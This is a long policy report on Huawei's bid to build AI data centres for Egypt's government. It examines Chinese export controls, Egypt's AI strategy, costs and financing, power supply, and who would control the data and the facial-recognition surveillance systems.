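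China's list divides technologies into prohibited ones, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they need a licence from the commerce ministry to export. To export anything else, they generally only have to file the contract with the ministry, as Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* explains. The draft would prohibit 14 more technologies and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

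The list controls technology, such as designs, know-how and technical services. China regulates the export of physical goods separately. Huawei's project would involve both, since Egypt would need the machines and people who knew how to connect, run and repair them. The draft would probably affect each part of the project as follows.

| Part of the project | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
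| Finished chips and cabinets | Mostly outside this list, though other export rules could apply |
| Designs or know-how for a computing cluster | A licence, if the technology matches a restricted entry |
| A Chinese AI model installed in Egypt | A licence, if the model contains restricted technology |
| A model in China that Egypt uses through a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Technology from AI agents that serve defence or core government work | Possibly prohibited |

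Global Times reports that the draft in the last row would ban exporting the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs and important national information systems. This would presumably protect systems that the Chinese state uses. Huawei and iFlytek cited Chinese police work as a reference in their presentation to Egypt, so they might have to show that they were selling a different product or an older version.

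Under the new list, Huawei might not need Beijing's approval simply to deliver chips. To supply a complete working system with software, training and technical support, it would at least have to file its contracts and could well need a licence. China has also required some companies to register certain technology transfers in advance since the day it published the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

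Beijing would probably approve a project that gave Huawei its first foreign customer for Ascend. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But a licence requirement would let officials delay the project if Chinese companies were still short of chips or if relations with Cairo worsened. Egypt could protect itself by making Huawei responsible for getting Chinese approval and withholding most of the payment until that approval was granted. The contract should also cover later software updates and repairs, which might need separate approval.

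## Why does Egypt want its own AI data centres, and can it pay for and power them?

Egypt wants AI data centres to run its own Arabic language model, improve government services, give local companies more computing power and eventually sell some of it abroad. It can probably afford a project the size Huawei has offered, and that project would use very little of the country's electricity. The five to seven "mega data centres" that the government described in October 2026 are much riskier, because Egypt has heavy debts and depends on imported gas.

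### The government's plan

Under the second edition of the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), which runs to 2030, the government hopes to have a national language model, more than 250 AI companies and a domestic data centre with enough accelerators for researchers and businesses by the end of the period. It also wants to keep Egyptian data inside the country, so renting servers abroad would not be enough.

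The strategy's best-known target is for information and communications technology (ICT) to contribute 7.7 per cent of GDP by 2030. That figure may have started out as a forecast of AI's contribution. The government's footnote leads to a study of AI's economic impact in the Middle East by the consulting firm PwC, and a chart later in the strategy gives 7.7 per cent as the contribution of AI. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* reported a goal of more than $42.7 billion from AI by the same year. If $42.7 billion were 7.7 per cent of GDP, the economy would be worth about $555 billion, which is plausible for Egypt, so the two figures look like parts of a single forecast about AI.

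The ICT sector includes phone companies and call centres, which could grow without new AI chips, but AI's contribution would come largely from the farms, hospitals and offices that used it.

The government also claims that when a country's score on a computing index rises by one point, its GDP rises by 1.8 per cent. The figure comes from a white paper promoted by Inspur, a Chinese company that sells servers. It describes a correlation, and rich countries buy more computers partly because they are rich. Egypt may well benefit from more computing power, but the figure is a poor guide to how much it should buy.

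Egypt is starting from a low base. The government lists a computer with 68 GPUs among its achievements so far. Even if all of them were H100s, Huawei's offer would provide about 14 times as much rated computing power.

Egypt could find it harder to recruit people to run the machines than to buy them. In one passage of the strategy, the government expects the number of AI specialists to double to 30,000, which implies that Egypt already has 15,000, but a note near the end gives the current number as 1,401. The government also worries about skilled researchers leaving for jobs abroad.

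Egypt's plan for buying hardware was sensible. Officials would survey ministries and industries, write a five-year report on their computing needs, negotiate with at least two manufacturers and then sign long-term contracts. A rival American offer would therefore suit the plan.

The government seems to have issued the tender before it had settled how much computing the country needed. In June 2026 it was preparing a separate national strategy for data centres and cloud computing, according to *Egypt Targets AI and Cloud Investment with National Data Centre Strategy* (Moawad, 2026). On 7 September, after Huawei's bid had become public, the communications minister, Raafat Hindy, said his ministry was still drafting the strategy. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Dostor reported that the finished document would set out how much storage and computing power the state and the economy needed. The tender's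 buyer may have done its own assessment privately.

### Karnak and government services

Egypt launched its national language model, Karnak, on 11 February 2026. In *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), the state technology agency ITIDA called Karnak the highest-ranking Arabic model in two size classes, 30 to 40 billion and 70 to 80 billion parameters, but did not name the ranking.

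The government also presented several applications, some of them built on Karnak:

- SIA, a tutor for high-school pupils studying Arabic and Egyptian history
- an assistant that helps citizens and small businesses understand laws and regulations
- AcQua, which checks the quality of calls to the government's Digital Egypt call centre
- medical tools that look for early signs of breast cancer and diabetic eye disease.

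Egypt built Karnak without a large data centre, by improving existing open-source models and retraining them on Egyptian and Arab material, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Karnak Chat, an Arabic AI Assistant Built on Local LLM*. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of new text would take Huawei's 1,408 training chips about 6 hours, but 68 H100s running at the same efficiency could do the same job in about two and a half days.

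A larger cluster would make more difference once many people used the model. Suppose 100,000 pupils were revising with a Karnak tutor on the same evening. If each received ten tokens a second, about as fast as anyone could read, they would need a million tokens a second in total. Each time a chip reads the model's parameters, it can use them to answer many people at once, so a 950DT serving 30 pupils could produce at most about 1,700 tokens a second. The tutor would therefore occupy nearly all of the 600 inference chips in Huawei's offer, leaving few for ministries.

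Hindy made a similar case, saying that Egyptian developers had built Karnak and other applications within the limits of local computing capacity, and that startups and researchers needed more to expand. He was speaking at the launch of the private Nvidia-based centre, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but a country with so few accelerators probably does have a shortage.

Ministries can rent some of their computing power. Before the tender became public, Egypt had discussed connecting Karnak to Microsoft's cloud infrastructure in the country, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt, Microsoft Explore Integration of Arabic LLM Karnak with Azure Cloud*. Renting would suit services such as the history tutor, which people use heavily before exams and much less in the summer. Police and military work is harder to put on a foreign company's cloud, which may be why the government wanted its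 own centres.

### Selling computing power abroad

Many of the submarine cables between Europe and Asia cross Egypt from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. Egypt already earns money from this traffic and now hopes to process some of the data as well, which would bring in foreign currency.

Egyptian officials and a group of American developers discussed using the cables for a large data centre and AI hub, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. The idea is technically sound. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel through 3,000 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance from Egypt to southern France, so a customer in Marseille would hardly notice that the computer was in Egypt.

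That customer would hardly notice if the computer were in Spain or Sweden, either. Good cables let Egypt compete, but someone renting accelerators will care more about price, reliable electricity and the type of chip. Egypt would need to convince investors that it could offer all three for years. Export revenue is also a weak argument for Huawei's bid in particular, because the tender was for state use.

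### What Egypt was planning besides the tender

The most concrete project was private. On 15 June 2026 the telecoms regulator licensed a subsidiary of Hassan Allam Holding, an Egyptian construction and investment group, to build and run data centres and sell cloud services. The company plans to spend about $400 million on the first phase and expand later, as O'Grady reported in *Egypt approves major data centre project* (2026). That budget would pay for a much larger project than the chips in Huawei's offer, but O'Grady describes the project as cloud infrastructure, and much of the space may go to ordinary servers.

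Five days later, the newspaper Al-Shorouk ran a headline in which the minister linked data centres to digital sovereignty and to exporting more digital services. By 20 September el-Sisi had ordered an expansion that included larger data centres, according to CairoScene's *President El-Sisi Directs Expansion of 5G, AI & Data Centres* (2026).

In October Hindy said that Egypt would build five to seven "mega data centres" over the next four to five years. Some would serve foreign customers by 2030 while others were still being built, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt targets up to 7 mega data centres in 5-year technology push*. Whitehead (2026) reported the same plan on 23 October in *Egypt Plans Up to Seven ‘Mega Data Centres’, Targets Exports by 2030*. The industry has no fixed definition of "mega", so the term could describe a site of 50 megawatts or 500.

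The plan fits how el-Sisi's government has tried to develop the country. *Egypt as a Middle Power*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center (Haggag, 2026), describes an economic model built on huge state-led projects such as the new capital east of Cairo. The presidency makes the big decisions, the ministries carry them out and the armed forces often manage the work. The government also treats these projects as proof that it is modernising Egypt, so it might approve a data centre with a weak business case.

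### How Huawei became so well established

Huawei has had its North African headquarters in Cairo since 1999. *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns* (El Kadi, 2022) examines how the company built up its position in Egypt and Algeria. Many of the contracts were secret, so El Kadi interviewed Huawei employees, subcontractors, customers, students and government officials in 2021 and 2022.

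Huawei succeeded partly because of price. Some analysts put its telecoms equipment at about 30 per cent cheaper than its competitors', although estimates vary widely. El Kadi thinks Huawei also succeeded because it adapted to what each government wanted. Egypt wanted jobs for its graduates and a technology industry that could export, so Huawei offered training and a local laboratory along with the equipment.

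Huawei invested $20 million in a Cairo training centre in 2005 and began opening academies in Egyptian universities in 2013. Under a 2019 agreement with three ministries, it planned to create 100 academies, train 1,200 engineers and certify 4,000 people. During the pandemic, Huawei waived its certification fees, while its American rival Cisco charged half price. Many of the students El Kadi interviewed chose Huawei's certificate because of the waiver, and the skills they gained were most useful to employers with Huawei equipment.

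In 2018 the state-owned phone company, Telecom Egypt, signed a $200 million deal with Huawei for its 4G network. By the time Egypt was choosing 5G suppliers, Washington was warning its partners against Chinese equipment. Haggag writes that Egypt used both Huawei and Finland's Nokia. Egypt may well hope to split its AI purchases the same way.

Huawei opened its first public cloud data centres in Egypt on 21 May 2024. Huawei Cloud (2024) called the service the first public cloud in the region and released an Arabic language model at the same event. Telecom Egypt, a state company, hosts the service, according to SAMENA Trends' *Telecom Egypt Partners with Huawei Cloud to Host Huawei’s First Public Cloud* (2024), so it already had a commercial interest in Huawei's cloud business two years before the bid.

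The size of Huawei's investment is less clear. allAfrica reported a pledge of $300 million over five years for the Egyptian cloud region. Fierce Network's *Huawei launches Egypt cloud region; releases new Arabic LLM* described a $430 million plan for North Africa, with $200 million for the cloud centre, $200 million for business partners and $30 million for training. The two figures may cover different things, and neither shows how much Huawei has spent. Haggag also mentions a $300 million technology fund, separate from Huawei's pledge and led by the Chinese company Tsinghua Unigroup, that was to develop data centres, chip design and Arabic AI applications.

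#### What did Egypt gain?

Egypt got modern networks, some jobs and many trained technicians. El Kadi estimated that Huawei employed about 1,000 people in the country, and that around 70 per cent of its staff in Egypt and Algeria were local.

Egypt gained much less of the knowledge it would need to develop similar technology itself. Employees told El Kadi that their training mainly covered Huawei's own products and that senior posts were closed to local people. Huawei opened its Cairo laboratory in 2017 to develop applications in fields such as public safety and education, but kept its most advanced research elsewhere. El Kadi points out that a company has no commercial reason to give away its best technology, and other foreign suppliers would probably behave similarly.

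This is a warning for the AI project. A short Huawei course might teach an engineer to replace a faulty card or restart a server, but to work independently, an Egyptian team would also need to adapt models to CANN, write its own kernels and diagnose failed training runs. If Egypt wants those skills, it should write them into the contract, perhaps by withholding the final payment until Egyptian engineers have run the system without Huawei's help.

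### Can Egypt afford it?

Huawei's price is not public, but at Chinese prices the chips would cost about $75 million, a small amount compared with other sums in Egypt's economy.

| Comparison | Amount | $75 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the Hassan Allam data centre | $400 million | 19% |
| National AI fund proposed in the strategy | $430–860 million | 9–17% |
| Fall in Suez Canal revenue from 2023 to 2024 | about $6 billion | 1.2% |
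| Egypt's 2024 agreement with the IMF | $8 billion | 0.9% |
| Emirati purchase and development deal on the Mediterranean coast, 2024 | $35 billion | 0.2% |

Even if the whole project cost $150 million, the government could pay for it if it wanted to, but it is harder to say what it would give up to do so.

By 2024 public debt was more than 90 per cent of GDP, according to Haggag, and servicing it took 61 per cent of government revenue. That left 39 per cent for everything else, including schools, hospitals and salaries. A data centre might be worth the money if it saved doctors time or helped farmers detect crop disease, but it would be hard to defend if it sat half empty because ministries had not prepared their data.

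Egypt also has to pay for imported chips in foreign currency, which it has run short of before. In 2023 a severe shortage of dollars disrupted imports, and inflation reached 38 per cent. In March 2024 the government let the pound fall, which made dollars, and therefore servers priced in dollars, about 60 per cent more expensive in pounds.

The devaluation helped Egypt secure the $8 billion IMF agreement, and the Emirati deal brought in more foreign money. The Suez Canal was normally one of the country's main sources of hard currency, but Yemen's Houthi movement drove much of the traffic away by attacking ships in the Red Sea. Canal revenue fell from about $10 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024, a loss equal to the price of Huawei's chips every four or five days.

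Under the IMF agreement, Egypt also committed to curbing public debt. A state loan for a data centre would add to that debt, while Hassan Allam's investors would pay most of the cost of their own project. This makes private investment attractive to the government, although the state could still have to pay if it guaranteed a company's loans or promised to rent a fixed amount of space.

#### Paying in yuan

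China offers Egypt one way around a shortage of dollars. In 2016 the two countries' central banks agreed a currency swap of 18 billion yuan. In a swap, Egypt's central bank receives yuan in exchange for Egyptian pounds, and the two banks later reverse the exchange. An Egyptian buyer could use some of the yuan to pay Huawei.

At Chinese prices, the chips would use less than 3 per cent of the original swap. Whether the swap would help depends on how much of it is still available and what else Egypt needs it for. Using it would also only postpone the problem, since Egypt must eventually return the yuan.

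#### How Chinese vendor credit works

Huawei has often been able to offer customers time to pay because Chinese state banks support it. El Kadi reports that the China Development Bank lent Huawei $10 billion in 2004 and twice as much in 2009. With vendor credit, the supplier finances the customer's purchase itself. With buyer's credit, a bank lends to the customer instead. A typical buyer's credit for a data centre would work like this:

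1. Huawei and the Egyptian buyer agree on a price.
2. A Chinese state bank lends the buyer most of the money, and usually pays it directly to Huawei as the work progresses.
3. Huawei delivers and installs the system.
4. The buyer repays the bank over several years, with interest.

Egypt has used Chinese finance before. According to Haggag, Chinese banks provided an estimated $2.76 billion in buyer's credit for the new capital's business district, which a Chinese state company is building. Telecom Egypt's 2018 deal with Huawei also had Chinese financial backing. A Chinese loan for the AI project would therefore be unsurprising, but reports of the bid include no financing terms.

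A cheap loan could make Huawei's offer look better than it is. If Egypt borrowed $75 million for the chips over ten years at 3 per cent interest, it would pay about $8.8 million a year. After five years, it would still owe about $40 million on chips that were probably due for replacement. A shorter loan would cost more each year but would better match the chips' useful life.

Egypt should also compare the total cost of each offer, because a supplier can make up for a low interest rate by charging more for the hardware. An American bid with a higher interest rate could still be cheaper overall.

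### Is there enough electricity?

Huawei's project would need only about 4 megawatts, which would make almost no difference to Egypt's national supply. Haggag reports that Egypt had 9,100 megawatts of renewable capacity alone by the end of 2025. The project's main problem would be getting power without interruptions.

Egypt suffered serious blackouts in the summer of 2023, as output from its largest gas field fell and people used more electricity to keep cool. Scheduled cuts continued into the summer of 2024, when they reached three hours a day in some areas. Egypt had been exporting liquefied natural gas but became a net energy importer, and it now relies heavily on gas from Israel. That supply is vulnerable too, because Israel temporarily shut its largest gas field several times as the region's conflicts escalated.

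By 2026 officials sounded more confident. In June, at the start of summer, the electricity minister said the grid was ready for the high demand ahead, according to a headline in Al-Shorouk. A single interruption to gas imports could still test that assurance.

A small government data centre could cope with short power cuts by running on batteries for the few minutes needed to start diesel generators. During a two-hour cut, generators supplying 4 megawatts would burn roughly 2,200 litres of fuel. If the backup failed, a training run would lose the work done since its last saved copy, but a police or hospital system might stop when people urgently needed it. The government could also exempt the centre from scheduled cuts, though nearby homes might then lose power for longer.

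Solar power can help with the cost, and the government wants data centres to use more of it. In Egypt's sunny climate, about 16 megawatts of panels might produce as much energy in a year as the Huawei project would use. But accelerators run through the night, so the centre would still need batteries or the grid. Renewables provided only 10.6 per cent of the country's electricity in 2022, against a national target of 20 per cent.

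The mega data centres would be much harder to power. Seven centres using 100 megawatts each would need 700 megawatts day and night. Gas power stations that were 50% efficient would burn about one large tanker load of liquefied gas a month to supply that. At a gas price of $12 per million British thermal units, each load would cost about $40 million. Egypt would have to pay for any imported gas in foreign currency, so the centres would need to earn at least that much abroad every month before they brought in any extra dollars.

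## Who would control the data and the surveillance systems?

Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt software that identifies people and vehicles on camera by checking them against a national population database. The servers would be in Egypt, but control would depend more on who held the encryption keys and administrator accounts. A strict contract could give the Egyptian state real control whether the supplier was Chinese or American. It would do much less to protect Egyptians from their own security agencies, because the country's privacy law exempts those agencies.

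### What Huawei and iFlytek proposed

Besides the recognition software, the companies offered what they called situation awareness, and described the whole package as a "one screen panoramic view of the city", according to The Next Web. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* also lists integration with the civil registry, which may be another name for the link to the population database.

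Because the companies' presentation showed the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security, the Egyptian system might resemble one that Chinese police already use. The published accounts don't describe its design, but systems of this kind generally work like this:

1. Cameras send video to a data centre, where software picks out faces and number plates.
2. An AI model turns each face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers describing its features. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists.
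3. The software compares the template with others made from the photographs on identity records, and returns the closest matches.
4. The matching record supplies a name, an identity number and an address. A number plate leads to a name through the vehicle register.
5. The system saves the time and place and shows the result on a map.

A camera alone records people without identifying them. If the footage were linked to identity records, a police officer could type in a name and see where that person had been for the past month, or get a list of everyone who attended a protest.

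Even a small order of chips could support surveillance on a large scale. If a model needs 50 billion operations to examine one frame of video and looks at ten frames a second, a 950DT running at 20 per cent of its 16-bit peak could analyse video from nearly 200 cameras. The 600 inference chips could therefore handle more than 100,000 cameras, though Egypt would need a lot of other equipment to carry and decode that much video.

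Searching the database takes even less computing. If each template were 512 numbers of two bytes each, templates for 70 million people would take about 72 gigabytes. They would fit in the memory of one 950DT, which could read them all in about a fiftieth of a second.

Searches of a large database also produce mistakes. Even if the software confused two strangers only once in every ten million comparisons, one search of 70 million photographs would turn up about seven wrong people. The records can be wrong too. The *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) from Masaar, an Egyptian digital rights group, discusses phone lines registered to people without their consent. If police linked phone records to the system, a line like that could lead them to the wrong person.

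### Why servers in Egypt do not settle control

The reports of the bid don't say who would hold the encryption keys and the other controls that Mohamed Magdy raised with Alhurra. If the suppliers ran the centre, as theCUBE Research claims they would, the arrangement would probably look like this unless Egypt negotiated something different:

| Control | What its holder can do | Likely holder in a supplier-run centre |
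|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Unlock stored records, or lock everyone else out | Huawei, which would manage the storage |
| Administrator access | Read or copy data, create accounts, change settings | Huawei for the machines, iFlytek for the recognition software |
| Remote maintenance | Log in from elsewhere to find and repair faults | Engineers at both companies, some of them probably in China |
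| Software updates | Change how the system works, or leave a fault unrepaired | Huawei for the chips' software, iFlytek for its models |
| Audit logs | See who searched for whom, and perhaps delete the evidence | The suppliers' administrators |

Encryption makes stored records unreadable without the key, even if someone steals the disk. But the chips must decrypt the data to process it, and an administrator with full access to the machine can often read it then. Egypt would therefore need to control the administrator accounts as well as the keys.

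Remote maintenance is useful because few engineers anywhere have experience with the 950DT, and a specialist in Shenzhen might fix in an hour a fault that would take a team in Cairo a week. The remote connection could also let that specialist see or copy data. Egypt could keep its military machines off the internet and have engineers bring in updates on a disk, but repairs would then take longer.

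Updates are harder to check. A supplier usually delivers them as finished programs that the customer can't easily read, and refusing them leaves known security flaws unfixed. In a facial recognition system, an update could also lower the similarity required for a match, which could make thousands more people suspects without any official having decided on it.

A Microsoft-run centre would raise most of the same problems. As theCUBE Research points out, the Americans wouldn't be offering a centre run by Egyptians either.

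### Huawei's record in African governments

The best-known allegation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Huawei equipped. theCUBE Research recounts a 2018 report in Le Monde that data had gone from the building to Shanghai every night for five years, and that listening devices were later found in the building and removed. All the parties denied the allegation, and nobody has publicly confirmed how any data left. Without that, it is impossible to say whether Huawei, a Chinese agency or an intruder was responsible, or even whether anyone took data.

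According to theCUBE Research, the Wall Street Journal found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted communications and track political opponents. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved. Huawei rejected the allegations.

theCUBE Research published this summary in an opinion piece that ends by offering readers a paid "Sovereignty Assessment", so its author has some interest in worrying them. The piece does report the denials and the gaps in the evidence, though. More generally, the Wilson Center notes that Huawei and other Chinese companies vehemently deny that their equipment in the region threatens data security or privacy.

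The Addis Ababa story, if true, would worry the Egyptian state, because it would mean that a foreign power had spied on the African Union even though the servers were on the Union's own premises. In Uganda and Zambia, however, the technicians were reportedly helping their customers. A security agency in Cairo might welcome such help, but an opposition politician would have good reason to fear it.

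### iFlytek's work for Chinese police

iFlytek's link to the Chinese police is better documented than Huawei's alleged spying in Africa. Human Rights Watch has documented that it supplied voiceprint technology to the Ministry of Public Security, according to theCUBE Research. A voiceprint is a numerical description of how someone's voice sounds, and police can use it to pick out a speaker on a recorded phone call much as they use a template to pick out a face.

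The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List over Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have subjected Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities to mass surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation says the United States sanctioned the company for facilitating that surveillance.

theCUBE Research goes further and says that Cairo is "effectively being provided with a deployment guide". That is too strong. One badge on one slide doesn't show that Egypt would get the same system as Xinjiang, and nobody has published the technical details. It is fair to conclude that iFlytek has experience in police surveillance and was willing to advertise it.

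iFlytek also has a history in Egypt. In 2020 it signed an agreement with the communications ministry to research Arabic speech recognition, speech synthesis and Chinese–Arabic translation, as reported in Enterprise's *Egypt signs Arabic Chinese language research agreement with Iflytek* (2020). Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, which is useful for a call centre or a dictation app. It would also let an agency search thousands of hours of recorded calls for a word, but there is no sign that the agreement covered this.

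### Which foreign governments could demand the data?

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Critics conclude that Huawei couldn't refuse if an agency asked for Egyptian data. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said the company would refuse. Outsiders can't check that promise, because the request and the answer would be secret.

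The American CLOUD Act of 2018 deals mainly with criminal investigations. With a valid legal order, US authorities can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. An investigator in Virginia could therefore demand that Microsoft hand over an Egyptian official's emails from its data centre in Cairo. Egypt is also exposed to American intelligence agencies, which have separate powers to collect foreigners' communications.

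How much either law matters depends on what the supplier does. If Nvidia only sold the chips and an Egyptian team ran them, it would have no Egyptian records to hand over. If Microsoft ran the cloud, it would have many, but it could hand over only encrypted data if Egypt alone held the keys. Huawei would have much less to give Beijing if its staff needed Egyptian permission to log in.

Washington could also withdraw an export licence. Chips already in Cairo would keep working, at least for a while, but replacements might stop arriving. theCUBE Research still considers the American risks easier to manage, because a customer can read the licence conditions and negotiate or challenge them, whereas an intelligence request to Huawei would never appear in a contract. This is a reasonable argument for preferring an American supplier, but it is weaker for military data, since few governments would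 want to depend on a foreign court to protect their secrets.

### What does Egypt's own privacy law cover?

On paper, Egypt's data protection law is fairly strict. The English text in Andersen's *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026) generally requires explicit consent before anyone collects or processes a person's data, and classes biometric data, such as face templates, as sensitive. A company needs a licence to handle sensitive data. The 2025 regulations also require a licence for cameras in public places and forbid facial recognition without legal authority or consent, according to Nour's *From Policy to Practice*.

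The law could also restrict remote maintenance, because it defines a cross-border data flow to include displaying or retrieving data as well as sending it. If an engineer in China opened an Egyptian hospital record to investigate a fault, that would probably count, and the hospital would need a licence.

But Article 3 exempts personal data held by "national security authorities". The law defines these as the presidency, the defence and interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency. These authorities can also exempt other data and have the regulator tell a company to change, erase or withhold records. The interior ministry runs the police, the civil registry and the vehicle register, so the exemption would cover most of the data the recognition system needs.

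After a leak, a hospital would have 72 hours to tell the regulator and would then have to inform its patients. But if the police lost the templates of 70 million faces, which people can't replace as they would a password, the law would not require the police to tell anyone.

The law leaves open whether its exemption for data that the authorities "hold" applies when a supplier runs the machines. A lawyer could argue that Huawei, as a processor, would also hold the data and would therefore need a licence and have to keep records. The interior ministry would presumably disagree.

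#### Enforcement in late 2026

The law dates from 2020, but the government didn't publish the detailed regulations until 1 November 2025, and organisations then had a year to comply. The regulator's acting chief executive, Suzanne El Akabaoui, said it would be fully operational by November 2026 and would help companies comply before starting full-scale inspections, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt’s data watchdog to be fully operational by November 2026*. It would step in sooner after a data breach or a well-founded complaint.

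The licensing rules were still confusing a week before the deadline. Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026) points out that the law gives the regulator 90 days to decide on an application, while the regulations give it 90 working days, or about 18 weeks instead of 13. If the regulator doesn't answer in time, the application fails, so a company could meet every requirement and still not get a licence.

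The law has started to affect private business. On 29 November Al-Shorouk reported that the financial regulator was making companies rewrite insurance policies to comply with it. The bodies that Article 3 exempts are unaffected.

### Surveillance in Egypt

Privacy International's *State of Privacy Egypt* describes three main intelligence agencies. The General Intelligence Directorate answers directly to the president, military intelligence to the defence ministry and Homeland Security to the interior ministry. All three report to bodies that the privacy law exempts.

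Rights groups object to the exemption because of these agencies' record. Access Now's *Egypt's new data protection law* accuses them of decades of documented human rights abuses and says the authorities have blocked websites and targeted journalists and human rights defenders in the name of national security and counterterrorism. Masaar's *Personal Data Protection Law* accepts that the state has legitimate aims but argues that the exemption should have been narrower.

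The Human Rights Foundation has the same concern about Huawei's offer, which it expects would give a "fully authoritarian regime" more power to watch its people and any dissidents. Nobody has bought the system, so this is a prediction, but it assumes only that the software works and that the agencies would use it as they have used their other powers, and both assumptions are modest.

The Egyptian government does not seem to have explained publicly why it wants the recognition system or who would be allowed to search it. It could make a reasonable case for the system, since the cameras can find a stolen car, a lost child or the driver in a hit-and-run. That case would be more convincing if the government also published the rules for using them.

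### Would an American offer limit surveillance?

Washington could write limits on police use into an export licence, but in August it was unclear whether it would, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. theCUBE Research guesses that Egypt would get AI surveillance from a different supplier, which is plausible. American officials have talked far more about keeping chips away from China than about what Egyptian police might do with them.

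Enforcing a limit would also be difficult if Egypt owned the machines. Nvidia can't see whether a chip in a police building is translating documents or matching faces. A cloud company can enforce a limit more easily because it can close an account. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

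That power might protect Egyptians from their government, but the government would want to avoid it by owning its data centre. The more control the Egyptian state has over the keys, accounts and logs, the less anyone outside it can restrain the police. A contract for data sovereignty therefore needs separate rules on surveillance, which Egypt would have to write itself.

### Contract terms that would give Egypt control

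theCUBE Research recommends that any government keep the encryption keys, administrator access, logs and AI models in its own hands. In practice, Egypt could ask either supplier for the following terms:

1. Egyptian staff hold the highest administrator accounts. A supplier's engineer gets a temporary account for one repair, and an Egyptian colleague watches and records the session.
2. An Egyptian body keeps the encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it.
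3. The system copies every log entry straight to a separate Egyptian computer that the supplier can't alter.
4. Egyptian engineers try each update on spare machines before installing it. The supplier promises security fixes for a fixed number of years and leaves a stock of spare parts in the country.
5. The population database stays on separate machines. The recognition software can send it one query at a time but can't copy it.
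6. Egypt owns the models it trains and can export its data in a format that other suppliers' systems can read. The contract states what leaving would cost.
7. Before anyone switches on the cameras, published rules set out who may search for a person, on what grounds and how long the records last. A judge or another outside body can read the logs.

The first term would take the most work, because Huawei has tended not to give local people senior posts in Egypt, and few Egyptian engineers have probably run an Ascend cluster. The suppliers might have to run the centre for the first year while they trained their replacements, with a handover date in the contract.

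US licence conditions might also make it hard for an American supplier to agree to this. According to theCUBE Research, US licences in the United Arab Emirates often restrict who may work at centres that Microsoft operates. Washington could impose similar restrictions in Egypt, so Cairo would need to see the draft licence before signing the contract.

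## What has Egypt decided since August 2026?

By early December 2026, Egypt had not publicly chosen a supplier for its government AI data centres. There are no known reports in Arabic or English of the tender being awarded, cancelled or delayed, so Huawei's bid is probably still pending. Separately, Egypt signed broad technology agreements with China at the start of September, and a week later three companies agreed to build a private data centre in Egypt with Nvidia's chips.

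| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 September | Technology agreements with China | Signed |
| Early September | Minister's meeting with an American consortium of data centre developers | Talks only |
| 8–9 September | Nvidia-based centre | Signed by the companies, then announced by the minister |
| 24 September | Memorandum between the communications ministry and Nvidia | Planned |
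| 16 November | Rented accelerators from Etisalat Business | Memorandum signed |
| 17 November | $750 million data centre by Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties | Announced |
| No date | Government tender that Huawei answered | No reported decision |

### Xi Jinping's visit

Xi arrived in Cairo on 1 September, six days after Bloomberg reported the Huawei bid. The visit officially marked the 70th anniversary of diplomatic relations between Egypt and China. The two countries signed 25 agreements, according to *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi’s Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

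Only five of these were important enough for the two presidents to attend the signing. Government agencies and companies signed more than 20 others, according to *China and Egypt Expand Their Economic and Security Partnership* (2026) by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. That makes at least 26, so Hamzawy's figure is probably a rounded total.

One of the five concerned AI, at least in the Chinese account. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the subjects of the documents signed in front of the presidents. Business Today Egypt instead lists an agreement on information technology between Egypt's communications ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. These are probably the same document, because the other subjects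 in the Chinese account all match agreements in the Egyptian one.

An agreement between a ministry and a planning agency could make a contract to buy Huawei's chips easier to arrange, but it is not one itself. The other 20 or so documents are harder to judge because the published summaries give only general fields such as technology, finance and transport. Companies signed some of them, and Huawei may well have signed something that week. It is unlikely to have been the data centre contract, because Bloomberg was still describing Huawei's offer as a bid on 9 September.

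#### What the joint statement covers

El-Sisi and Xi also issued a joint statement with 21 points, which the Egyptian side published in English as the Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). Three passages deal with AI or the equipment it needs:

- The presidents encouraged Egyptian and Chinese companies to carry out joint projects in AI, as well as in renewable energy, digital transformation and manufacturing.
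- They agreed to expand cooperation in advanced technology, including cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity, and to exchange expertise in these fields.
- Egypt praised China's initiative to launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but did not promise to join it.

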